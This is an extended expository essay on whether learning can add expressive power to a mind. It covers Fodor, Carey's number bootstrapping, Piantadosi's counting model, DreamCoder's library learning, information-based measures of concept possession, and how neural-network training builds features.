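Her counterexample is the indigo bunting, a bird that migrates at night and steers by the stars. A nestling learns where north is by watching the sky turn and storing the pattern of stars around the centre of rotation. It cannot be born knowing which star marks north, because that changes over thousands of years as the earth's axis shifts direction. In a planetarium, experimenters made the sky rotate around a different point, and the birds later used that point as north. So a bunting can learn any of a very large number of patterns, but it computes the one it learns from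 what it sees, without storing a list of possible patterns or comparing them.

Carey says that for "one more", a child needs only to notice the difference between groups of one, two and three objects. The tracking system can already detect this difference, and doing so requires far less than understanding that every number has a successor.

The bunting example shows that a learner need not store everything it could learn, but it does not settle whether "exactly seven" could be built from the child's primitives. Carey accepts that this is a real question, and that nobody can answer it without knowing what logical abilities toddlers have. If those abilities proved sufficient to express arithmetic, she writes, "I would certainly back away" from the claim that learning to count increases expressive power. She would still maintain that her account describes how children come to use numbers. She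 and Rey therefore agree about functional power, but her claim about semantic power depends on facts about toddlers' logical abilities that she does not yet have.

### A computer model that learns to count

Other critics complained that Carey's account was too vague, since she does not say exactly what computation turns the analogy into a rule. Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman set out to show that a precise version could work. Their model looks for a rule that takes a group of objects and returns a number word. It builds its rules from 15 primitives:

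- three tests for whether a group has exactly one, two or three members;
- four operations on groups, such as picking out one object or removing some objects from the rest;
- the logical operations AND, OR, NOT and IF;
- three operations on the memorised list of words, including NEXT, which gives the following word;
- an operation called L, which applies the whole rule to another group.

A two-knower's rule uses only a few of these. If the group has one member, say "one"; if it has two, say "two"; otherwise, give no answer. The full counter's rule is hardly any longer:

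*If the group has one member, say "one". Otherwise, set one member aside, apply this same rule to the rest, and say the next word.*

Given three ducks, the rule sets one aside and finds the word for the remaining two. To do that, it sets another aside, which leaves one duck, and the word for one duck is "one". The word for two ducks is the next word in the list, "two", and the word for three ducks is the one after that, "three". A rule that applies itself in this way is recursive, and this one works until the list of words runs out.

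The model uses Bayes' theorem to choose among rules, like the learner with the coin. It gives simpler rules a higher starting probability and applies an additional penalty to recursive rules, because they take more memory and time to run.

The data are pairs of words and groups, such as "two" with two cats. Piantadosi and colleagues generated them to match the frequency of each number word in recordings of adults talking to children aged 20 to 40 months, where "one" is by far the most common. They also mislabelled some of the groups at random. In their main run, a rule that gives an answer assigns a probability of 0.775 to that word and 0.025 to each of the other nine. A rule that gives no answer assigns 0.1 to every word, so it scores better than a rule that gives a wrong answer but worse than one that gives the right answer.

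After very little data, the one-knower's rule becomes the most probable, since it is short and explains the most common word. The rules for two-knowers and three-knowers then take over in turn. Meanwhile, every correctly labelled group of four or more multiplies the odds of the full counter's rule against the three-knower's by 0.775/0.1 = 7.75. In the main run, the penalty on recursion is a factor of about 72 billion. If the two rules were otherwise equally simple and no group had a wrong label, 13 such examples would be enough to outweigh it. The change is sudden because the new rule replaces all the old meanings, instead of adding one for "four", and gives the right word for every group up to ten. After 200 examples, the three most probable rules all count correctly.

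The model matches children in the order of the stages and the suddenness of the last one. It does not predict when the last stage comes, because that depends on the penalty, which its designers set by hand. With no extra penalty, the model becomes a full counter just after the one-knower stage, and with a very large one, it stays a four-knower for a long time. The pattern does hold for penalties spanning about 19 orders of magnitude. The timing also depends on the primitives. Without its tests for groups of two and three, the model would start counting earlier.

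The model partly answers Rips and colleagues. It can express systems like Jan's, such as one that restarts after "five", but the rule for this is longer, and ordinary data count against it. When the designers labelled groups of six as "one", groups of seven as "two" and so on, the model learned the restarting system instead, so its design does not force the ordinary numbers on the learner. But the model is given the list of number words, and Jan's problem came from the list. If the word after "nine" is "none", the full counter's rule will produce the same answers as Jan. Piantadosi and colleagues say they have not dealt with this version of the problem. They suggest that a learner who has found a new word 50 times in a row would expect another the 51st time, but their model does not include that step.

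### Was recursion built in?

The model had recursion from the start in the form of the primitive L, which applies whatever rule the model is currently evaluating. Many rules that use L are useless or never finish. Piantadosi and colleagues stress that L is not a successor function, which would take a number and return the next one. They add that in the full version of their formal language, the lambda calculus, recursion follows from the ways of combining functions, so a learner would not need it as a separate primitive.

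This defends the model against the charge that it starts out knowing the numbers, but it does not show that the model gains any expressive power. The full counter's rule could be composed from the 15 primitives before the model saw any examples, and learning made it probable. The designers themselves say that "novelty results from compositionality." NEXT was available to their two-knower, which never uses it, as well as to their full counter, which uses it all the time. In the terms used for F and G, the model composes existing primitives and does not acquire a new one. It therefore fits Fodor's 1975 argument well, since it learns by testing hypotheses it could already express.

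Piantadosi and colleagues reject Fodor's 1981 conclusion that single-word concepts such as BUREAUCRAT must be innate. They argue that a language of thought as powerful as a programming language could express BUREAUCRAT as a combination of suitable primitives, though they do not specify the combination.

### Do children learn this way?

Carey agrees that a child with these 15 primitives could learn to count by combining them, but doubts that children do. She argues that nothing explains why the child would consider only these 15, and that adding everything else a three-year-old knows would vastly increase the number of possible rules. Even with 15, the model's search found about 11,000 rules worth comparing. Its designers can answer that they were asking what an ideal learner would conclude from the data and did not mean the search to imitate a child's thinking.

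Her other objection, which is harder to answer, is that knowing what "one", "two" and "three" mean plays no part in how the model's learner becomes a full counter. The learner adopts the new rule only because it has heard larger numbers used correctly. In Carey's account, the child draws the analogy from those early meanings, so a three-knower might become a full counter without hearing any such examples.

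She supports this with a study of Alex, a grey parrot whom the psychologist Irene Pepperberg had trained for over 30 years. Alex had learned to use "three" and "four" for groups of objects, then "two" and "five", then "one" and "six". He had also learned to say these words for the written numerals. Pepperberg then spent about a year teaching him names for the numerals 7 and 8, without showing him that they had anything to do with quantity. In a few hours of further training, he learned that 6 is less than 7 and 7 is less than 8.

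He had never heard the new words used for groups of seven or eight objects. The first time an experimenter showed him seven objects and asked how many there were, he gave the word for seven. The first time he saw eight, he said "seven" and immediately corrected himself. When asked to pick the group of seven or eight blocks from three groups, he was right 11 times out of 12, where guessing would have given about four.

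The 2012 model could not have done this, because it needs examples of groups with the right labels. Alex could not have been using the full counter's rule either, since nobody had taught him to recite the words in order. His training was consistent with "seven" meaning any number above six, and he chose the meaning that continued the pattern. Alex is a single, very unusual parrot, but he shows that a learner can get from order to exact quantity without the examples that the model requires. This doesn't establish that a learner can go beyond what it could already express, because Alex understood "six" and could compare numbers, so he may have been able to represent one more than six before he had a word for it.

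Piantadosi and colleagues describe an experiment that could decide between the two accounts for children. Three-knowers would hear only small numbers for a while. If children learn by analogy, some of them should become full counters anyway, while the model predicts that none would. Piantadosi and colleagues note that withholding larger numbers from a child might be unethical. There is evidence that children who hear more talk about numbers learn their meanings sooner, even after allowing for family background. This fits both the model and Carey's account, since Carey holds that children need to hear "one", "two" and "three" before they can draw the analogy.

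Even a clear result in favour of analogy would leave Rey's question open, because a child might use analogy to reach a concept that logic could also have built. To answer it, psychologists would have to find out whether toddlers have anything like IF, NOT and recursion that they can combine freely. Carey guesses that they do not, and that children's early logic is built into particular abilities until further bootstrapping makes it available for general use. By 2014 her laboratory had studied this for four years, and she expected the work to take at least ten more.

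## How naming combinations extends a limited mind

Carey and Rey could not settle whether a toddler's primitives are already enough to express "exactly seven". Rule and Piantadosi propose a general answer to such questions for people. They argue that a human mind can already express anything a computer could compute, so learning cannot add to its expressive power. In their view, learning instead changes which ideas a mind with limited memory can reach and how much outside information it needs to reach them.

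### Nothing left to express

In 1936 Turing described a simple imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following fixed rules. Some of these machines are universal, which means they can do whatever any other such machine can do, given a description of it. Common programming languages are universal in the same sense, given enough memory. If the Church-Turing thesis is correct, universal systems can carry out every possible computation, so adding a new operation to one may shorten some programs but can't make anything newly computable.

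Universal systems can be very simple. Rule 110, for example, is a row of black and white squares with eight rules for changing each square according to its own colour and its neighbours' colours. One rule turns a black square white if it sits between two black squares. With the right starting row, Rule 110 can carry out any computation. The operations F and G do not form a universal system, since no sequence of them reverses every string, and adding reversal would enlarge their closure. But a Python programmer can already write F, G and reversal, so a built-in command for reversal would only save typing.

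Rule and Piantadosi give two main reasons for thinking that human minds are universal. Turing modelled his machine on a person calculating with pencil and paper, and many people learn to use universal systems, such as programming languages, and to reason about what those systems will do. Rule and Piantadosi say they mean that any computation could form part of a mind's own workings, not only that a person could carry it out by following rules. Their reasons are suggestive but not decisive, because they also fit the weaker claim about following rules. Someone who works through Rule 110 on paper shows that a person with enough paper can carry out any computation, but not that the person's own concepts can combine to express everything that the paper can.

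Fodor could also object that a concept is more than a computation, since in his theory a symbol's meaning depends on what activates it. Rule and Piantadosi answer that if the mind is a computation, then concepts, as parts of the mind, must be computations too. Their answer covers how a mind stores and uses a symbol for dogs, but not how the symbol comes to be connected to dogs.

If minds are universal, Fodor's 1975 conclusion that people can't learn a more powerful language than the one they already have is true, because no such language exists. But people can still learn new things, just as programmers can write new Python programs. Turing resolved his own puzzle about learning machines similarly. He wrote that the machine's basic rules stay fixed, and that the rules learning changes are "of a rather less pretentious kind, claiming only an ephemeral validity".

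Rule and Piantadosi use the same idea against Fodor's 1981 claim that most single-word concepts have no parts. A text file consists of bits, not smaller files. CARBURETOR might likewise consist of simple computations that are not themselves concepts. English may have no words for such parts, which would explain why nobody can define "paint". The argument shows that every concept, if it is a computation, can be described in terms of simpler computations. It does not show that people build their concepts from such parts, and Rule and Piantadosi leave open what the mind's primitives are.

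### Five symbols at a time

No actual mind has unlimited memory. Rule and Piantadosi imagine a mind that can combine at most five symbols in a single thought, so it can't directly form a thought that needs six. But it can combine three symbols, name the combination, and then use the name as a single symbol. After doing this twice, it can express a six-symbol thought with two symbols. Psychologists call this chunking.

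For example, suppose the operation G adds three to the first digit of a string. Turning 12345 into 22345 takes seven Gs, so a learner that can plan only five steps cannot plan it. But if the learner gives three Gs in a row the name H, it can plan H, H, G, which takes only three steps.

To see how much chunking can add, suppose a mind has ten symbols and can think any string of one to five of them. The number of possible thoughts is

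10 + 10² + 10³ + 10⁴ + 10⁵ = 111,110.

If the mind names two chunks of three symbols each, it has twelve symbols to combine, and the number of strings becomes

12 + 12² + 12³ + 12⁴ + 12⁵ = 271,452.

Some of these are duplicates, because the mind can still spell out a chunk one symbol at a time. If the six symbols in the two chunks are all different, there are 914 duplicates, which leaves 270,538 different thoughts. These include all the original 111,110. The other 159,428 are new, and each would take between six and fifteen of the original symbols to spell out.

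The new thoughts are still a tiny fraction of all the longer strings. The two chunks bring within reach only 7,996 of the million strings of six original symbols, and only 32 of the 10¹⁵ strings of fifteen. Chunking therefore helps only if the learner names combinations that it will need again.

### A program that builds its own library

Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, describe a system that chooses which combinations to name. DreamCoder solves problems by writing short computer programs. Each problem consists of a few examples, such as some lists of numbers and the same lists in sorted order. DreamCoder repeats a cycle of three phases:

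- While "awake", it searches for a program that solves each problem, trying the most probable programs first.
- In the "abstraction" phase, it looks for pieces that its solutions have in common. It names a piece and adds it to its library if this shortens the solutions by more than it lengthens the library.
- In the "dreaming" phase, it trains a neural network to guess which pieces a problem will need. The training uses both real problems and problems that DreamCoder makes up by running random programs.

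For instance, DreamCoder may find one program that doubles every number in a list and another that subtracts one from every number. The two programs share a pattern, but the way they are written may hide it. DreamCoder therefore considers other ways of writing them, about 10¹⁴ in this example, which it stores in a compact form. It finds that both programs can use an operation that applies any given change to every item in a list. Programmers call this operation "map".

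Later names build on earlier ones. In one set of problems, DreamCoder learned an operation that filters a list, used it to find the largest number, used that to find the *n*th largest number, and used that to sort. Its sorting program makes five calls to the library, and DreamCoder found it in less than ten minutes. The starting operations could already express the same program, but it takes 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that finding it by brute force would take more than 10⁷² years.

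Ellis and colleagues also tested DreamCoder on 108 text-editing problems, such as working out from examples how to turn full names into initials. With ten minutes for each problem, it solved 3.7% before learning and 79.6% afterwards. In another test, it started with arithmetic and general list operations and learned 93% of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities. It first built vector operations, then a general pattern for inverse-square laws, which it used for Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electric force.

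DreamCoder's most basic starting point was a small set of operations from the 1959 programming language Lisp, plus recursion. From these, it solved all 20 of its test exercises, which were like those in introductory programming courses, and rediscovered "map" and many other standard operations. This took about a year of total processor time.

Naming can also make a search harder, because every new name is one more option to consider at each step. Ellis and colleagues estimate the difficulty of a search as roughly the number of likely options at each step, raised to the power of the number of steps. If the mind with ten symbols is looking for a string that consists of its two chunks, naming them reduces the candidates from a million six-symbol strings to 144 two-symbol strings. But if it is looking for a five-symbol string that contains neither chunk, naming them raises the number of candidates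 from 100,000 to 248,832.

DreamCoder's neural network reduces the amount of searching by ruling out unlikely options. On drawing and tower-building problems, the full system solved nearly all the test problems. None of the alternatives, which included versions without the network or without the growing library, solved more than 60%. So DreamCoder's success depends both on naming combinations and on learning when to use each name.

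### Do people reuse what they have named?

In *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition*, Zhao, Lucas and Bramley (2023) tested whether people build on their earlier ideas in this way. Participants saw a "magic egg" touch a stick and change the number of segments in it. The hidden rule was to multiply the number of segments by the number of stripes on the egg, then subtract the number of spots. An egg with two stripes and one spot would turn a stick of three segments into one of five.

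One group saw three examples in which only the stripes mattered, then three harder ones. Another group saw the harder examples first. Both groups eventually saw the same six examples, and the earlier ones stayed on the screen. Yet the group that began with the easier examples predicted the effects of new eggs correctly 44.7% of the time, compared with 22.6% for the other group. In the first group, 37.8% of participants could describe the rule, compared with 6% in the second. Most people who began with the harder examples came up with complicated rules, and half of these people kept their rules or made them more complicated after seeing the easier examples.

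In further experiments, all six examples fitted two equally complex rules. One was to multiply by the stripes and then subtract the spots, and the other was to subtract first and then multiply. Of the participants who saw the multiplication examples first, 25.4% described the first rule, compared with 8.7% of those who saw the subtraction examples first. We would expect this if people treated their first discovery as a unit and built their next rule around it.

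*Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which people could name combinations explicitly. The 60 participants built black-and-white patterns on a grid by combining and transforming a few basic ones. They could save any pattern as a "helper" for reuse, and 58 of them did so at least once. Their solutions averaged 3.93 steps in one experiment and 4.51 in the other. Without helpers, the same patterns would have taken 8.64 and 9.56. As the patterns became more complex, people still took about three to five steps.

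This looks like the mind that can handle only five symbols at a time, but the experiments do not show that people have such a limit. The researchers designed each pattern to be only a step or two away from an earlier pattern or a useful helper, and participants could see their work on the screen. The second experiment is more informative about how people choose what to name. People's most popular helpers were more useful for the whole series of patterns than those chosen by a DreamCoder-style program, which considers only the problems it has already solved. Hernandez Cano and colleagues conclude that people try to name what they will need later, but the researchers have not yet built a model that does this.

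### Fodor's answer about memory limits

Fodor had considered memory limits in 1975. According to Rule and Piantadosi, he accepted that a mind with more memory might be able to express more concepts, but doubted that learning could bring this about. He also thought such limits were theoretically uninteresting, because his argument was about what a mind could express with unlimited resources.

Chunking answers his doubt about learning. The mind in the example can still combine only five symbols, but those five can now express more because a symbol can stand for a combination the mind has already named. Evidence can also guide which combinations get named. DreamCoder names pieces that have helped to solve several problems, so this kind of change is quite unlike the effects of a pill or a blow to the head.

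His other point is harder to answer. If the mind could name combinations from the start, then it could always have reached the strings of fifteen symbols by having several thoughts in a row. In that sense the strings were already in its closure, and chunking has increased only what Rey calls functional expressive power. Rule and Piantadosi reply that Fodor has in mind a learner with unlimited memory and limited primitives, while people probably have universal primitives and limited memory. If the primitives are universal, an unlimited mind has no expressive power to gain, so asking whether learning can increase expressive power makes sense only for a limited mind. Chunking can increase what a limited mind is able to express in practice.

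This reply depends on human primitives being universal. A learner that has only F can give a name to two or three rotations in a row, but no combination of rotations will add three to a digit. If people lack a primitive in this way, chunking will not supply it, and Fodor's 1975 argument still applies.

But Fodor was wrong to dismiss memory limits as uninteresting. Predicting what a learner will be able to do next year requires knowing more than its closure. DreamCoder's starting operations were enough to sort lists, but whether it could find a sorting program in ten minutes depended on which operations it had already named.

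### Possession by degrees

Fodor treats having a concept as a yes-or-no matter. Rule and Piantadosi propose measuring it in bits instead. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options, so choosing among *N* equally likely options takes log₂ *N* bits.

They explain the idea with word processors that can display J. R. R. Tolkien's novel *The Hobbit*. The book has about 489,000 characters. Since English text is fairly predictable, they estimate that specifying all of it takes about 587,000 bits. An ordinary word processor can display the book only if someone types it in, so practically all the information comes from the typist. A program with a button that displays the whole book must already contain the text in some form, since a single click could not supply that much information.

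A program with 19 unlabelled buttons, one for each chapter, would fall between these extremes. The user must press the buttons in the right order, out of 19! = 121,645,100,408,832,000 possible orders. The user therefore supplies log₂ 19!, or about 57 bits, and the program supplies the rest.

For any concept *c*, Rule and Piantadosi call the total information needed to specify it T(*c*). They call the information that the learner must still get from outside R(*c*). The difference is what the learner already has:

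degree of possession = T(*c*) − R(*c*).

Their last word processor has a button for each of the book's roughly 4,850 sentences. Putting the sentences in order takes about 52,393 bits, so the program possesses about 91% of the book. They give 36,316 bits and 94% because they used the natural logarithm of 4,850!. A number of bits requires the logarithm to base 2, which they used correctly for the chapters.

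| Program | R, in bits | T − R, in bits | Share possessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard only | about 587,000 | about 0 | about 0% |
| One button per sentence | 52,393 | 534,607 | 91% |
| One button per chapter | 57 | 586,943 | 99.99% |
| One button for the book | almost 0 | almost 587,000 | almost 100% |

All four programs can display any text, so they have the same expressive power and differ only in how much the user has to add. Rule and Piantadosi think that human learning consists mostly of reducing R for useful concepts. Someone who has to build CARBURETOR from very simple computations needs about as much information as the concept contains, and might get it from a class on car repair. After the class, a glance under the bonnet may be enough to bring the concept to mind.

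R can also be larger than T, which makes the degree of possession negative. Rule and Piantadosi suggest this may be true of RELATIVITY for people used to thinking of space and time in Newton's terms. If a concept is outside a learner's closure, as G is for a learner that can only do F, no amount of information will help, and R is infinite. The measure therefore preserves the distinction Fodor cared about, but adds many degrees of possession among the concepts a learner can reach.

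### Is changing a belief the same as gaining a concept?

Fodor distinguished learning a concept from becoming more confident in a hypothesis. Rule and Piantadosi think this distinction is less sharp than he believed. Selecting a hypothesis with probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits, so evidence that makes a hypothesis more probable also reduces R. The learner in the earlier example first gave the trick coin a probability of 1 in 1,000, so selecting that hypothesis took about 10 bits. It took 1.4 bits after ten heads in a row and about 0.1 after fifteen.

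But evidence can also make a hypothesis less probable. If the coin alternates between heads and tails, each pair of tosses adds about 2.4 bits to the number needed to select the trick-coin hypothesis. After ten pairs, the learner needs about 34 bits. By this measure, it has lost much of its grasp of the concept of a trick coin. Yet it has only learned that this coin isn't one, and it still has the concept, just as people who stop believing in unicorns still have the concept of a unicorn.

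Rule and Piantadosi could reply that possession depends on the context. The learner needs many bits to select the trick coin as an explanation of these tosses, but few to think about trick coins when someone mentions them. This reply seems right, but it means that a value of R is meaningful only when the task is specified.

### Which language to count in

The number of bits also depends on the code. The estimate of 587,000 bits for *The Hobbit* takes advantage of regularities in English. Suppose instead that the program uses a keyboard with 64 keys and treats them all as equally likely. Each key press then supplies 6 bits, and typing the book takes 2,934,000 bits, about five times the estimate for T. By the formula, the program's degree of possession is far below zero, but the program only lacks information about English. Unlike someone steeped in Newton's physics, it has no bias against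 the book. Avoiding such results requires calculating T and R with the same assumptions about what is likely.

The figure of 52,393 bits assumes that the user will press each sentence button exactly once. If any button could come next at every step, the user would have to supply 4,850 × log₂ 4,850 bits, or about 59,400, and the program would possess 90% of the book.

Rule and Piantadosi point to a mathematical result that limits the problem for T. One standard measure of total information is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. Switching from one universal programming language to another changes this length by at most a constant that is the same for everything we might measure. But the constant can be large. In a language with a single built-in symbol for *The Hobbit*, a program for the book needs only a few bits, so the constant relating this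 language to an ordinary one must be at least about 587,000 bits, as large as the quantity we wanted to measure.

The choice of language for T matters less when we compare the same learner before and after learning. T is the same both times, so it cancels out, and the gain in possession equals the reduction in R. It is therefore safer to claim that someone's possession of a concept grew by 20 bits than to claim that they possess 91% of it.

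### Measuring R in people and in language models

To measure R in a person, Rule and Piantadosi suggest counting the examples the person needs and the information in each. In the experiment with the made-up word "flurg", each yes-or-no answer supplies at most one bit, so a volunteer who settles on GREEN after six answers got at most six bits from them. But the volunteer also learned something from the cards, since a pack that varies only in shape and colour already suggests what kind of concept to look for.

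People also do not use all the information they receive. Zhao and colleagues' two groups saw the same six examples, yet one was much more likely to find the rule. For this reason, Rule and Piantadosi define R as the information a learner must extract, however often it has to see the same thing. This information is harder to observe than the number of examples. The two researchers measure what a learner possesses only for the part of the mind that selects concepts, so a person's own memory can count as an outside source. Psychologists would have to decide where that part ends before measuring R, and Rule and Piantadosi report no measurements in people.

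Researchers can come closer to measuring this in language models, because a model assigns a probability to every possible answer. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) define a measure of how much useful information a model absorbs during training. Before the model trains on each example, they record how many bits it would take to encode the correct answer using the model's current predictions. They add these up, then subtract the bits the fully trained model would need for the same number of new examples.

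Suppose the training data contain 100 yes-or-no questions. If the answers are random, the model needs about one bit for each, both during training and afterwards. The result is 100 − 100 = 0 bits, because the model has received a lot of information but learned nothing that helps with new questions. If the answers follow a rule that the model picks up after four examples, it needs about four bits in total during training and almost none afterwards, so the result is about four bits. This measure is similar to R because it counts only information that the learner extracts and can reuse, but it also depends on the training method.

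The total amount of information in a model can also be measured roughly. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) define how much of a text a model has memorised as the information in the text minus the information still needed to reproduce it given the model. This has the same form as T − R. They measure information as Kolmogorov complexity, which nobody can compute exactly, so they estimate it from the probabilities that models assign to the text.

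Morris and colleagues measured how much a model can hold by training small models on random sequences, which contain a known amount of information and no patterns to learn. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter (parameters are mostly the network's weights). At that rate, about 163,000 parameters could hold the 587,000 bits of *The Hobbit*. Their smallest models had about half that many parameters, and current language models have billions.

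A model can also produce an answer that it has never stored. Morris and colleagues give the example of 2¹⁰⁰, which has 31 digits. A model that multiplies reliably needs no further information to produce this number, even if it has never seen those digits. They therefore separate what a model has memorised about particular texts from what it has learned about the patterns behind them.

Two more studies suggest that R is sometimes very small for skills a language model seems to lack. *Bits That Count* (2026) uses Donoway and colleagues' measure and reports that when training brings out a capability the model already has, a few bits from a single example can often unlock much of the model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close as much as half the performance gap between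 a pretrained model and a fully trained one. Even at 32 bits each, 100 parameters can hold only 3,200 bits, about a tenth of an average chapter of *The Hobbit*.

Such a small amount of information could not contain a complex skill, so most of the skill must already have been in the model. But a small R shows this only when T is large. A model can learn to answer "57" to every question from very few bits because there is little to learn.

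## How training builds features in a neural network

If a few bits of training can bring out a complex skill in a language model, the model must have got most of that skill from earlier training. But pretraining starts with random weights, and a network with random weights does nothing useful. During pretraining, the network either gains new parts or selects from parts it already had.

Fodor's 1975 argument suggests that training only selects from a set of hypotheses that already exists. Rule and Piantadosi describe each possible setting of a network's weights as a hypothesis about how to turn inputs into outputs. A tiny network with 100 weights of 32 bits each has 2³²⁰⁰ possible settings, and this set is fixed before the network sees an example.

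A feature is a quantity that a neural network computes from its input and uses to produce its output, such as how much one part of a picture looks like an edge. Some training methods can only choose among the features a network has at the start, while others change the features themselves.

### Finding a good network inside a random one

In the most literal kind of selection, training only chooses which of a network's connections to use and never changes their weights. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) trained image-recognition networks with random weights this way. Their method gives each connection a score, adjusts the scores during training, and uses only the highest-scoring connections in each layer. In the most successful version, all the weights in a layer had the same size, and only their signs were random.

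The researchers tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A network using only 20.6 million of its roughly 69 million random weights classified 73.3% of the test photographs correctly, the same share as a smaller network with 21.8 million trained weights. Training all the larger network's weights in the ordinary way gave 78.1%, so selecting weights without training them came within five percentage points of full training.

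Ramanujan and colleagues explain why a good selection should exist. If each of S possible subnetworks has a tiny probability q of working well, the probability that none of them does is roughly (1 − q)^S, the same formula as for k failed attempts in pass@k. S grows extremely fast as the network gets wider, so this probability falls towards zero. *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) proves that a random network with twice as many layers and enough width almost certainly contains a close copy of any given network whose weights are not too large. For example, if a trained network has a connection with weight 0.37, a wide enough random network will almost certainly contain a path of two connections whose weights multiply to about 0.37, and cutting the neighbouring connections leaves this path to do the same job.

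The random network could not already recognise photographs, because it only guesses when all its connections are in use. Specifying which 30% of the connections to keep takes about 0.88 bits per connection, or 60 million bits, which is about 100 times the information in *The Hobbit*. Training may not have to supply all of these bits, because many other selections might work as well. But random weights contain no information about dogs or cars, so any such information that the architecture does not provide must come from the photographs. Malach and colleagues also show that, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard, no efficient method is guaranteed to find the best selection.

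Removing connections also changes the features and can build new ones, because a neuron that adds up 100 inputs responds to different things once it has lost 70 of them. Removing only whole neurons from a network with one hidden layer just selects among existing features, since the remaining neurons respond exactly as before. Malach and colleagues found that this method is much weaker. It is equivalent to keeping random features and training only the final weights that combine them, which can't efficiently imitate even a single ordinary neuron.

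### Training that leaves the features alone

A network can also keep its original features when training is free to change every weight. If the weights move only slightly from their starting values θ₀, the output for an input x is approximately

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) contains one number for each weight, which measures how much the output would change if that weight changed slightly. These numbers act as features of x. The starting weights fix their values for each input, so training can choose how much of each feature to add but cannot alter the features themselves. Researchers call this lazy training.

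The model f(x; θ) = sin(θx) has one weight, which starts at θ₀ = 1. Its lazy version can produce only sin x plus a multiple of x cos x. It therefore cannot produce sin 2x, which the full model produces when θ = 2.

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that almost any model becomes lazy if its output starts at zero and the designer multiplies it by a large enough number. Tiny changes in the weights then produce large changes in the output, so the model can fit its training data without moving far. They compared lazy and ordinary versions of two networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, and added a published result for a method that uses random features:

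| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, lazy | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| VGG-11, lazy | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| Random features | not given | 84.2% |
| VGG-11, ordinary | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| ResNet, ordinary | 99.4% | 91.0% |

The lazy networks did far worse, but their fixed features explain only part of the shortfall. These networks did not fit even their training pictures, which Chizat and colleagues attribute to numerical difficulties. Another group reached 77.4% with a specially designed lazy network. The gap between 84.2% and 91.0% is a fairer estimate of what learning features adds on this task.

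The distinction between lazy training and feature learning is not completely sharp. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) argues that, under a different definition of "feature", features evolve in lazy networks too. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) points out that networks that change their features can do so in very different ways. The limit in the sin 2x example still holds, because a lazy model can only add up functions that its starting weights determine.

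### Three inputs out of fifty

This limit is severe in a task called sparse parity. The learner sees 50 inputs, each +1 or −1, and must predict the product of three of them, say the 4th, 17th and 31st. It isn't told which three matter, and there are 50 × 49 × 48 / 6 = 19,600 possibilities. A learner that guesses the 4th, 17th and 32nd will be right half the time, the same as if all three guesses were wrong, so its accuracy doesn't show that two of them are correct.

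A learner with fixed features could have one feature for each of the 19,600 triples and learn to rely on the right one. With far fewer features, it would need large weights. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) gives a bound that relates the number of features, D, to the maximum length of the weight vector, R, when the vector of feature values has length at most 1. For the learner to have at most half the error score of one that always outputs zero, whichever triple is right, D × R² must be at least 0.5² × 19,600 = 4,900. This requirement grows quickly with the number of relevant inputs. With ten relevant inputs out of 50, there are about 10.3 billion combinations, and D × R² must be at least about 2.6 billion.

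Networks that learn features need far less than this. Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on parity tasks, including one in which only four of 30 inputs were relevant, leaving 27,405 possible sets of four. Even networks with ten hidden neurons, and so only a few hundred weights, learned this task perfectly in at least a fifth of the runs at a suitable learning rate. In most cases, accuracy stayed near chance for a long time and then rose suddenly.

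Networks don't seem to spend the long wait searching at random, although it looks that way. If they had been guessing, some would have finished much earlier than usual, but none did in a million runs. The starting weights also largely determined how long a run took, regardless of which examples the network then saw.

In a simple example, only two of 51 inputs are relevant, and the answer is their product, x₁x₂. A neuron starts with equal weights on all the inputs and is active when most of them are +1. Training changes each weight according to how well the product of the answer and that weight's input matches the neuron's activity. For the first input, this product is x₁x₂x₁, which equals x₂ because x₁ × x₁ is always 1. Any single input agrees with the majority slightly more often than not, so x₂ partly matches the neuron's activity. For an irrelevant input such as x₃, the product is x₁x₂x₃,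 which is almost unrelated to the majority. On average, the first step of training therefore changes the relevant weights 49 times as much as the irrelevant ones.

This difference is hard to detect at first with a limited number of examples, but it accumulates over many steps while the accuracy still looks like chance. Barak and colleagues proved that standard networks can learn this way when the number of relevant inputs is even. For three relevant inputs, their evidence on standard networks is experimental.

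The network therefore never lists the 19,600 triples or tests them one by one. In this respect it resembles Carey's indigo bunting. *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (2020) proves that a neural network's advantage over fixed features can be exponential for a related family of parity tasks.

### Features in language models

These results concern small networks and artificial tasks, and most are old. More recent work indicates that feature learning matters in transformers, the architecture behind most language models. A mechanism called "attention" determines which parts of a text a transformer combines. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026) examines a very simple task, recognising whether a sequence contains a particular symbol that the model is not given in advance. When attention stays fixed and only the rest of the model learns, the model fails unless it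 has many attention units in parallel.

*Don't be lazy* (Dey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines the rules developers use to adjust a language model's settings as they make it larger, and finds that some of these rules leave layers of deep models in the lazy regime. The paper's own rule divides each layer's contribution by the number of layers, rather than by its square root, and keeps every layer learning features. Models with 1.9 billion parameters needed 11.8% less computation under this rule than under a common earlier one when both models had their best shape, and 34.4% less when both had 179 layers. Part of this saving arises because settings tuned on a two-layer model continue to work in much deeper ones under the new rule. The experiment does not separate this effect from that of feature learning.

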